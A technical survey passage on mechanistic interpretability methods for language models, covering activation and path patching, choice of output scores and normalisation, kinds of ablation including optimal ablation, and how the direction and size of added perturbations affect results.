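*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of mechanistic interpretability by the unit that researchers intervene on. The largest common unit is the residual stream after one layer, at one position. Replacing it takes few runs, since there is only one per layer and position, and usually has a large effect. But, as in the GPT-2 XL experiment of Meng and colleagues, the result doesn't identify the component responsible. Replacing the output of one attention layer or MLP isolates what that layer adds, and replacing one head's output narrows this to what that head adds.

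Some researchers patch several adjacent layers together to get a clearer signal. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers separately and adding up the effects. For groups of three, five and ten layers in GPT-2 XL, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest summed effect, respectively. A peak from joint patching should therefore be attributed to the whole group, because no single layer in it needs to have a large effect.

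Patching single neurons gives finer detail, but the effects are often tiny and, as Kramár and colleagues note, a neuron may not correspond to any one meaningful feature. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units and moving to smaller ones where effects appear. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) follows this order to study Gemma-2 9B on addition problems whose answers are all one too high. Patching by position pointed to a few layers at the final equals sign and at the answers to the earlier examples. The researchers then patched individual heads and used the results to choose which connections between heads to test.

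#### Single connections

When a researcher replaces an attention head's output, every later component can respond to the change, so the experiment doesn't show whether the head affects the model's output directly or through another head. Path patching instead tests one connection at a time.

To test the connection from head A to head B, Wang and colleagues run the model on the original prompt, give A its activation from the contrast prompt, freeze every head except A and B at its original value, and record B's activation. They then run the original prompt again, give B the recorded activation, and let everything after it run normally. The change in the score is the effect of A through B. Because they recompute the MLPs instead of freezing them, the connection includes any route from A to B that passes through MLPs.

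Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, that each add their output to a running sum. Its output for an input x is

f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. A researcher can put the contrast input in any of the four places and leave the original in the others. If a hypothesis about which paths matter is correct, using the contrast input on all the other paths should leave the output unchanged.

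Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which continue repeated text. If a text contains "Nathan", for example, these heads help the model complete a later "N" with "athan". A simple published account of how the heads work explained only 28.2% of their effect in a two-layer model. Allowing more paths through the first layer, mostly ones that stay at the same token, raised the share explained to 48.6%. Replacing the whole heads would have shown that they mattered, but not how much of their effect the simple account left out.

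Studying individual paths requires many more tests. In networks like the example, each further layer doubles the number of paths. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) considered only connections between pairs of components in the later layers, but still had 8,790 to test in Gemma 2 2B and 195,865 in Qwen3 8B. They used gradients to estimate the effects.

#### Subspaces and features

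A researcher can also replace one direction of an activation and leave the rest. If a is the current activation, a′ the replacement, and w a direction of length one, the patched activation is

a + (w·a′ − w·a)w

With a = (2, 5), a′ = (6, 1) and w = (1, 0), the result is (6, 5). For a subspace of several dimensions, the formula is a + P(a′ − a), where the matrix P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace.

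Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the subspace. It starts from a hypothesis about what the model stores, such as the position of the repeated name in the Mary and John task. The hypothesis predicts how the answer should change if that stored item came from another prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace until swapping the activations within it between runs produces the predicted answers as often as possible. The method can find information spread over many neurons, but it needs a hypothesis and many pairs of prompts to train on. It may also find a direction that can change the answer even though the model does not normally use it.

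Sparse autoencoders don't require such a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers patch a feature by changing how strongly it is present in the activation. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but researchers must first train the autoencoder, and it never reproduces an activation exactly. If the information under study is in the part it leaves out, patching the features won't reveal it.

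### Output scores

The choice of output score can change which components appear to matter. Suppose that "Paris" has a logit of 1 and "Rome" a logit of 3 in the contrast run, and that the clean run reverses these values. In both runs, all the other words together have as much weight as one token with a logit of 3. Three different patches to the contrast run would then have these effects:

| Score | "Paris" up by 1 | "Rome" down by 1 | Both up by 1 |
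|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability of "Paris" | +9.2 points | +2.7 points | +2.7 points |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | +0.90 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Reduction in KL divergence from the clean output | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit difference doesn't change when a patch raises both cities' logits equally. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between them, but it hides the components that make the model name a city at all. The score also rises as much when a patch lowers the wrong city's logit as when it raises the right one's, and a patch could lower the wrong one simply by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

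They still trust the logit difference most when scores disagree, because it suits the way transformers add up their components' outputs. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference gets the same score whatever the others have contributed, but its effect on probability depends on where the logit difference starts. With only two possible tokens, adding 2 raises the right token's probability from 27% to 73% if the logit difference starts at −1, but only from 0.2% to 1.8% if it starts at −6. Log-probability avoids this problem for unlikely answers, but it hardly changes once the answer is nearly certain. If the logit difference starts at 4, adding 2 raises the log-probability by less than 0.02.

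KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run. It suits tasks with no obvious wrong answer to compare with, but it also counts changes to words unrelated to the task. Accuracy is the coarsest score. All three patches in the table leave "Rome" ahead of "Paris", so none of them changes the accuracy. Accuracy is more useful for checking a complete circuit than for finding its parts. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses it only on examples that the model answers correctly before any patching, since otherwise there is no correct behaviour to restore.

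Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of score could change the result of an experiment. They patched groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at each token of a subject's name. When they substituted another name for the original, the effects at the last token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens measured by probability, but 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they disrupted the name with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token mattered more than the middle ones by probability but less by logit difference. This weakens the evidence for the earlier claim by Meng and colleagues that the model recalls facts mainly at the last token of the name.

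Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Both heads met this threshold under logit difference and KL divergence, but only one did under probability. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the contrast run, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to count. When they used contrast prompts with three unrelated names, that probability fell to 0.0005. Neither head then met the threshold under probability, though both still did under logit difference.

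Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, but this last problem doesn't depend on size, because no patch can push a probability below zero. The logit difference also has a weakness, as Kramár and colleagues point out. It depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses, and that choice may not be meaningful when several continuations are plausible. They used log-probability for their main results.

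### Normalised scores and averages

To compare effects across prompts, researchers often divide by the difference between the clean and contrast runs:

(patched − contrast) / (clean − contrast)

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the contrast run and 1.4 after patching, the normalised score is (1.4 + 1.0)/4.0 = 0.6. This means that the patch restored 60% of the gap between the clean and contrast runs in a denoising experiment, or removed 40% of it in a noising experiment.

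Scores outside the range from 0 to 1 are not necessarily errors. A patched value of 3.4 gives a score of 1.1, which can happen if the patch restores a component that supports the right answer while components that oppose it stay at their contrast values. A patched value of −1.4 gives −0.1, meaning the patch moved the output further from the clean answer. Scores inside the range can also mislead, because a patch that destroyed any preference between the two answers would bring the logit difference to 0 and still score 0.25.

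Small denominators make the score unstable. If the clean and contrast runs score 3.0 and 2.9, a change of 0.1 counts as complete restoration. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) avoids this by using only examples in which the two runs clearly prefer opposite next tokens. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) leaves out cases where the original difference is too small, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Limiting the values this way keeps extremes from dominating an average, but it hides harmful patches and overshoot. Another remedy is to sum the numerators and denominators separately before dividing. If patches restore 2 out of 4 on one pair of prompts and 0.2 out of 0.1 on another, the average of the ratios is 1.25, while the ratio of the totals is 0.54.

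Dividing by a large baseline error can make a poor explanation look good. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that is usually right and very confident. Replacing its whole input with an unrelated one makes its error very large, so even a poor hypothesis seems to explain nearly 100% of the behaviour. They suggest dividing instead by the error of a model that treats all answers as equally likely.

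Averages can also hide effects. If a component raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Garg and Beck report the average absolute change, which would be 1 in this case. However, this measure doesn't show the direction of the effect, and small irrelevant changes add up instead of cancelling out.

Researchers sometimes want effects to cancel across prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Some components will favour an animal only because its name is common. If the prompts include the same pairs with "smaller" in place of "bigger", the animal with the common name is the correct answer half the time, so the effect of these components averages out. Components that use information about the animals' sizes still raise the score on both versions.

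### Behaviour spread over a long answer

The scores described so far depend on a single next token, but some behaviours, such as following an instruction or writing in verse, appear only over many tokens. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that token-level scores are often too narrow to show whether a model has taken up an instruction and is still following it.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score whole responses. They ask a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to answer in prose and once in verse, and save both answers. They then run the model on the prose prompt, give one head its activation from the verse prompt, and compute

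log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

Each answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The unpatched score is not subtracted, but it is the same for every head, so subtracting it would not change their ranking.

They tested the method on verse, refusal and flattery in three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters. To check its choice of attention heads, they altered the top-ranked ones to push the model towards the target behaviour and had another language model judge the text. On average, this succeeded 40% of the time with heads selected by patching, 34% with heads selected by probes and 27% with random heads. But in one test on verse in the Qwen model, the probes' heads succeeded 45% of the time and the patching heads 20%. The comparison measures how well altering the heads controls the model, which is only indirect evidence about what they normally do.

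Cheng and colleagues study steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to encourage or prevent a behaviour, in this case refusal. They feed the model its steered answer one token at a time. At each position, the score is the logit difference between the steered model's preferred token and the unsteered model's. They average this score over the positions where the two models disagree. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) handles open-ended answers without a second answer. Its contrast input is the prompt followed by padding tokens, as if the model had not yet written anything.

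These methods all score existing text, so they can't show what a patched model would generate. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) instead generates up to 4,096 tokens after each patch, for every layer and three types of component. Running 215 examples on one processor took from a few hours, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to about a day. The patch applies only while the model processes the prompt, since otherwise it would also overwrite the activations of every new token.

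Researchers can also patch an activation during generation. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) takes a run that is going wrong, replaces the residual stream at one generated token with the activation from a correct answer, and lets the model continue. Control conditions test whether any correct-looking activation, or any change at all, would redirect the text just as well. Each condition has only 24 trials from eight prompts, enough to detect only large differences. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) also classifies the text that follows a patch. In Llama 3.1 8B, patches from verbs that led the model to write out its full reasoning succeeded more than 60% of the time.

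A model may need a component to answer directly but not when it reasons in writing first. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests whether Gemma-4-26B, a model that handles images and text, can find the option that shares an abstract relation with an example. Patching individual heads showed that a few accounted for almost all of the effect on the logit difference between the options. With the three strongest heads set to zero, the model did no better than guessing when it answered directly, but it got every answer right when it reasoned in writing first.

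### How models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right option and then give its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used patching to study these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of their prompts includes the statement that an object is white, followed by a question about its colour with the options (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown.

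In the first experiments, a probe at the line break after the last option could find the position of the right option. With the letters shuffled, it could still find the position but no longer the letter. The letter became readable only near the end of the prompt. This suggested that the models choose an option first and look up its letter later.

The patching experiments used two kinds of contrast prompt, both based on a prompt whose options began with (A) white and (B) grey. One swapped the letters, giving (B) white and (A) grey, and the other swapped the texts, giving (A) grey and (B) white. Both swaps changed the correct letter from A to B. The experiments then patched the residual stream at the line breaks after the two affected options. Activations were matched either by letter, so that option A received the activation of the original option A, or by text, so that "white" received the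 activation of the original "white". The patch either replaced the whole vector or changed it only along the direction that a probe had found for "this option is correct". The score was the normalised logit of the original answer, A.

| Model and swap | Probe direction, by letter | Probe direction, by text | Whole vector, by letter | Whole vector, by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
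| Llama, texts | 0.75 | −0.28 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, letters | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen, texts | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Changing the probe direction restored much of the original answer when Wong and colleagues matched options by letter, and almost none when they matched them by text. They conclude that this direction is tied to the letter, but a simpler explanation is that it records only whether an option is correct, regardless of its letter. "White" is the correct option in both prompts, so matching by text replaces one "correct" signal with another and should change little. Matching by letter puts the "correct" signal on the wrong option, and the model then chooses that option's letter.

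Replacing the whole vector gave different results in the two models. With the texts swapped, matching by letter worked poorly in Llama, but in Qwen it worked better than matching by text. In Llama, changing one direction had a larger effect (0.75) than replacing the whole vector that contains it (0.18). Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole vector clashed with the surrounding text.

They also patched the subspace that a second probe used to identify the winning option. Patching it at the line break after the last option had almost no effect, but patching it at the opening bracket just before the answer raised the score sharply, sometimes above 1. They take this as support for their account, in which the models settle on an option early and turn it into a letter at the end.

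The evidence for the late step is stronger because patching there changed the answer. The evidence for the early step comes mainly from the probes, which don't show that the model uses the information at the last line break. The negative result isn't decisive either, since the models may store the early choice in directions the probe didn't find. Both models are small, and all the prompts followed one format. The score used a single logit, so a patch that raised the logits of all four letters would also have counted as restoring the answer. Scoring the difference between the A and B logits would have ruled this out.

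## Choosing the replacement value

Activation patching takes its replacement from a prompt that the researcher chose for contrast. Ablation aims more broadly to remove whatever a component contributes about the input and measure how much worse the model does. A network has no setting for "no information", so the researcher has to put some other vector in the component's place, just as someone who masks part of an image has to fill the gap. In GPT-2 small, the choice of vector can change the measured importance of a typical component by a factor of nine.

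### Six kinds of ablation

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let L(x, r) be the loss when the model runs on x with r in place of a(x). The loss measures how much the output differs from the model's normal output on x, for example by KL divergence. The average of L over many inputs is the ablation loss, and a component with a higher ablation loss counts as more important. The six common methods differ only in their choice of r.

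| Ablation | Replacement r | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing | Later layers treat zero as neutral |
| Mean | The average of a(X) over inputs X | A sample of inputs | The average activation is neutral |
| Resample | a(X′), for a random input X′ unrelated to x | A sample of inputs | Another input's activation fits into this run |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is a contrast prompt matched to x | A matched prompt for every input | The two prompts differ only in the detail under study |
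| Gaussian noise | a(x) + z, where z is random | A noise level | Noise hides the information and disrupts nothing else |
| Optimal | The constant with the lowest average L(X, r) | A sample of inputs, a loss and training | Some constant does little harm |

Zero ablation amounts to deleting the component, because every component in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that mean ablation leaves a fixed bias in the component's place. Zero may be far from any value the component normally takes. It is a safer choice for a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. But Li and Janson (2024) warn in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that dropout also encourages a model to spread each computation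 over many components, which makes the model harder to interpret.

Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position. This can leak information when prompts differ in length, because the mean at the last position of the longest prompt comes from that prompt alone. Li and Janson avoid the leak by pooling the later positions, which only some prompts reach.

Counterfactual ablation is the same operation as noising, and some papers also call it resample ablation. In this section, resample ablation means drawing the other input at random. Researchers who use Gaussian noise usually add it to the embeddings of a few key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation. No formula gives the best constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

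In zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, the replacement value is independent of the input x, so it gives the model no information about x. Li and Janson call these methods total. Counterfactual ablation and Gaussian noise are partial, because their replacement values, a(π(x)) and a(x) + z, still depend on x.

### Deleted and misleading information

A replacement can raise the loss in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input x that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The new value may make the model treat x as a different input, or it may conflict with information from other components, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

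Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs, and a single component determines which of two labels it gives a probability of 1. If the component's information were missing, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its normal output would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Both cases remove the information about the true input, so the extra divergence comes entirely from the false information in the inserted activation.

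Misleading activations and unnatural ones are different. The other activations in a network often almost determine the value of any one component, so nearly every replacement creates a combination that never occurs in a normal run. This is harmless if later layers respond to the new value as they would to the old one. But the swapped activation in the classifier is natural and still completely misleads the model. Tests for unnatural activations therefore can't rule out misleading ones.

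### Why the best constant gives the lowest loss

All total methods remove all the component's information about the particular input, so if one gives a higher loss than another, the excess must come from the value it inserts. Li and Janson therefore choose the method with the lowest loss, and a short proof shows that the value this method inserts is always a constant.

Let g(r) be the average of L(X, r) over all inputs X when r stays fixed, and let r* be the constant with the lowest g. Suppose another method draws its replacement R at random, independently of X. Because R is independent of X, the average loss over the cases in which R equals r is just g(r). Averaging over R as well gives

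average of L(X, R) = average of g(R) ≥ g(r*)

The inequality holds because g is never below g(r*), so its average can't be either. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which R is constant. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or Gaussian noise, whose replacements depend on the input. It also assumes that the researcher finds the true minimum and compares the methods on the same loss and inputs.

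For example, suppose a component equals 4 or 6 with equal chance and the model outputs its square, so the normal output is 16 or 36. Let the loss be the squared difference from the normal output. A constant r then has an average loss of

((r² − 16)² + (r² − 36)²)/2 = 100 + (r² − 26)²

This is lowest when r² = 26, or r ≈ 5.10.

| Replacement | Output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 776 |
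| Resample | 16 or 36, at random | 200 |
| Mean (5) | 25 | 101 |
| Best constant (about 5.10) | 26 | 100 |

Under Li and Janson's interpretation, 100 of zero ablation's loss comes from losing the information, and the other 676 comes from the misleading value.

The mean works well here because the square function is nearly straight between 4 and 6. If the output is a linear function of the component and the loss is squared error, the mean is the best constant. But the mean can also be a very poor choice. If the component is always −5 or 5, the output is always 25, so resampling adds no error. Replacing the component with its mean, 0, changes the output to 0 and gives a squared error of 625.

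The partial methods can raise the loss by more or less than the best constant does. In the original example, a counterfactual that always swaps 4 and 6 raises the loss by 400, while one that leaves the component unchanged doesn't raise it at all. Noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times that of the component, raises the loss by 1,179 on average. This is a larger increase than zero ablation causes, even though the noisy value still carries some information about the original.

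### Evidence from GPT-2 and a benchmark

Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary and John task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers in turn and measuring the loss by KL divergence. For the median component, the optimal-ablation loss was 11.1% of the zero-ablation loss, 17.7% of the resample loss and 33.0% of the mean-ablation loss. If the extra loss from the older methods comes from misleading information, most of what they measure on this task is a side effect of the replacement.

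Optimal ablation is proven to have the lowest loss of the total ablation methods, so these ratios can't show that it ranks components any better. To test the rankings, Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which changed only the names in the prompt and so should mislead the model less. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. This supports optimal ablation to the extent that counterfactual ablation is a good standard. For the median component, the optimal-ablation loss was 88.9% of the counterfactual loss, but the averages over all components were 0.0035 for optimal ablation and 0.0296 for counterfactual ablation. The two methods must therefore give very different losses for a few components with large effects.

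The ablation method also affects how good a circuit looks. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections and ablated the rest, the best circuit they found with optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best one with counterfactual ablation, 62% less than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resample ablation. With the other methods, an automated search also found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the circuit Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand, but with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as a sign that optimal ablation is the fairer test, since the manual circuit is based on a detailed understanding of the model. But the constants trained for optimal ablation might make up for parts that the manual circuit lacks.

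*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, independently compares replacement values. Its main score measures how far circuits of various sizes are from matching the full model's logit difference, where 0 is best. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, circuits chosen with counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with optimal constants. But the benchmark also used counterfactual activations to test the circuits, which favours circuits found in the same way.

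The benchmark includes one model trained to contain a known circuit, which allows a direct check of whether each method ranks the true connections above the others. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Neither result shows an advantage for optimal ablation over mean ablation. However, the benchmark did not test Li and Janson's full method, because it estimated effects from gradients and trained the constants separately from the circuit.

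### Limits of optimal ablation

The search for the best constant has no term that keeps the constant close to values the model produces. In the squaring example, −5.10 is as good a constant as 5.10, although the component is never negative. Li and Janson restrict each head's constant to directions in which the head can write, but the constant may still be a vector that the head never writes.

Such a constant could activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The low loss would then show what the remaining components can do, which may differ from what they usually do. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. This argument is weaker than it looks, since GPT-2 small has backup heads that compensate when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding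 them.

An experiment with random circuits provides a better argument. If trained constants could produce the behaviour on their own, a random circuit would do well with constants fitted for everything outside it. On the Mary and John task, random circuits had an average loss of 2.723 with optimal ablation, against 0.176 for a circuit chosen by the researchers' search algorithm. On a second task the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. Li and Janson trained the constants for only 200 steps here, instead of the usual 10,000, but report that longer training made little difference to a smaller set of random circuits. The experiment shows that the constants can't turn just any set of components into a working circuit, but not whether they can make a partly correct circuit look complete.

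Optimal ablation also measures only how well the model could do without the component's information about the input. Like activation patching, it misses contributions that never vary. If a component always equals 5 and the model outputs its square, mean, resample and optimal ablation all have zero loss, while zero ablation has a loss of 625. Someone who plans to delete a component needs to know the effect of setting it to zero, unless they can leave a constant in its place. Resample or counterfactual ablation is better for finding out what happens when a component sends the wrong signal, because optimal ablation tries to minimise the misleading information whose effect is being measured.

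Optimal ablation is also difficult in practice because the best constant depends on the task, the loss and which other components the researcher has ablated. A search that removes connections one at a time would have to retrain the constants for every candidate circuit, which Li and Janson call intractable. Their search algorithm instead trains the constants and selects the connections at the same time. *MIB* notes that optimal ablation takes too long to run as models grow.

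### When to use a matched counterfactual

A matched counterfactual is preferable when the question concerns one detail of the prompt. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. The matched prompt changes 1889 to 1801, so that any plausible ending is valid. Activations from this prompt lack the information that the year must be later than 1889 but still fit the sentence, the topic and the century. This partial replacement is an advantage here because the researcher wants to keep the rest.

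When the match is this close, counterfactual ablation can do less damage than the best constant. In Li and Janson's comparison with random circuits, the selected circuit for Greater-Than had a loss of 0.021 with counterfactual ablation and 0.029 with optimal ablation, although more training might have lowered the loss with optimal ablation. On the Mary and John task, optimal ablation had the lower loss, at 0.176 compared with 0.191 for counterfactual ablation.

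As with all patching, the results are limited to the chosen contrast. *MIB* notes, for example, that choosing the right name over a random one is a different task from producing the right name.

In resample ablation, even prompts of equal length can match poorly if they have different kinds of tokens in the same positions. The Greater-Than prompts all follow one template, so a randomly chosen prompt lines up well with the original, and the selected circuit had a loss of 0.056. The loss was 1.779 for the Mary and John prompts, which follow several templates, so a random replacement may put the activation for "argument" where the original has "store".

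Li and Janson argue that it may be impossible to build a matched prompt for some questions, because the change under study also moves other tokens. Their examples include adding "not" to a sentence, swapping the order of two directions and misspelling a word.

Broad behaviours are harder to handle. A researcher may want to use ordinary text instead of templates to find which components have no role in grammar or arithmetic, but an ordinary paragraph usually has no version that differs only in whether it requires grammar. Mean and optimal ablation are more suitable here because they can use the same vector at any position. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson used one constant for all positions after the first and still got low losses.

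### Gaussian noise and token replacement

Zhang and Nanda also compared noise with token replacement, which swaps a word for a similar one, in tests on groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring the layers at the last token of the subject's name gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely visible one with token replacement. Across groups of different sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

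This gap may arise partly because the two methods remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum still gives the model a landmark, but heavy noise may hide the fact that the subject is a landmark. Restoring a layer after adding noise can then bring back that general information as well as the landmark's identity. So a higher peak with noise isn't necessarily an error, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it is. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

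They did find signs that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. In the Mary and John task, they changed the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts, either by adding noise or by replacing it with the other name. The name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right answer. After token replacement, the heads kept this pattern, with the two names switching roles. After noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

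Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49). When they used noise, the probability and KL divergence metrics also indicated that one early head was harming performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend token replacement where possible, and noise only where the tokens don't align or no similar word exists.

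As a different remedy, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% on intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored groups of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt. The best group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

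The constant therefore separates important layers from unimportant ones more clearly. But Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each restored part to make its restoration work as well as possible. This training raises the peaks, even though they measured the effects on held-out prompts. The low values for the unimportant layers are more convincing, because they are low even though training raised them too.

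### Whether findings survive a different replacement

The most practical check is to repeat a study with another replacement. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used two gradient-based methods to select a circuit for each task, set the circuit to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were not specific to their tasks. With one of the selection methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points.

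With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the two gaps were 1.6 and 36.1 points, so the conclusion held. The accuracy drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. Some individual results changed. One measure captures how much more harm it does to remove the neuron circuits than to remove a random set. In two Llama models, this measure fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.36 and 0.39 with the second selection method.

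Other results depend more on the replacement value. García-Carrasco and colleagues worked backwards through GPT-2 small, permanently removing each component whose ablation had little effect on how the model completes three-letter acronyms. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs gave inconsistent results. With mean ablation, they shrank it by 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving only two attention heads and all the MLP layers.

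In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the replacement value affects how well ablating one head at a time identifies backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. A ranking that also accounts for how heads compensate for each other scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whatever the replacement, so a better replacement alone would not have made single-head ablation perform as well.

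A circuit that works with one replacement value can fail completely with another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, and tests the resulting circuits by replacing the activations on all other connections with those from a contrast prompt. With mean ablation instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation had an accuracy of 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92.

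The number of replaced connections probably explains much of the difference from Li and Subramani's result. They ablated the circuit and left most of the model running normally, whereas a test of whether a circuit is sufficient ablates nearly everything outside it. *Circuit Condensation* reports that ordinary circuits are similarly sensitive to the replacement value when a comparable share of connections is ablated, and that circuits that still work when the value changes generally keep most of the network. A small circuit that is sufficient with one replacement value may therefore fail with another.

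## Choosing the direction and size of an added perturbation

A researcher can also add a vector to an activation instead of replacing it. The altered activation is a + su, where a is the original activation, u is a vector of length one that sets the direction, and s is the size of the change. This method needs no second prompt and can test any direction at any size. But the result depends heavily on both choices. The same direction can look important or irrelevant depending on s and on what the researcher compares it with.

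### Keeping the length fixed

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP, so these parts respond mainly to its direction. The longer the original activation, the less a given added vector changes that direction. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 5 by 45°, but turns one of length 50 by less than 6°. If the added vector makes the activation longer, the outputs of later layers also change its direction less.

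To remove these differences, researchers can rotate the activation and keep its length constant. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use the formula

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

Here α is the angle of rotation, ‖a‖ is the length of a, d is the direction under test and d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. For a = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), d⊥ is (0.64, −0.48). Rotating a by 30° gives about (4.60, 1.96), which still has length 5.

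Comparisons between directions are hard to interpret when the perturbations differ in size. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a model stayed coherent when the researchers added three times a vector for autonomy, but collapsed when they added three times a vector for deference. The paper gives this as evidence that coherence depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long as the autonomy vector, so these two results can't show whether direction or size caused the collapse.

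### Activation plateaus

Small changes to a normal activation often have almost no effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, a flat stretch they call an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from random vectors instead of activations the model had computed.

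In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another. In one pair, the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". The output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to the second prompt's. With two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers divided each change by the total change for that pair, so the steady rate doesn't mean the output moved far.

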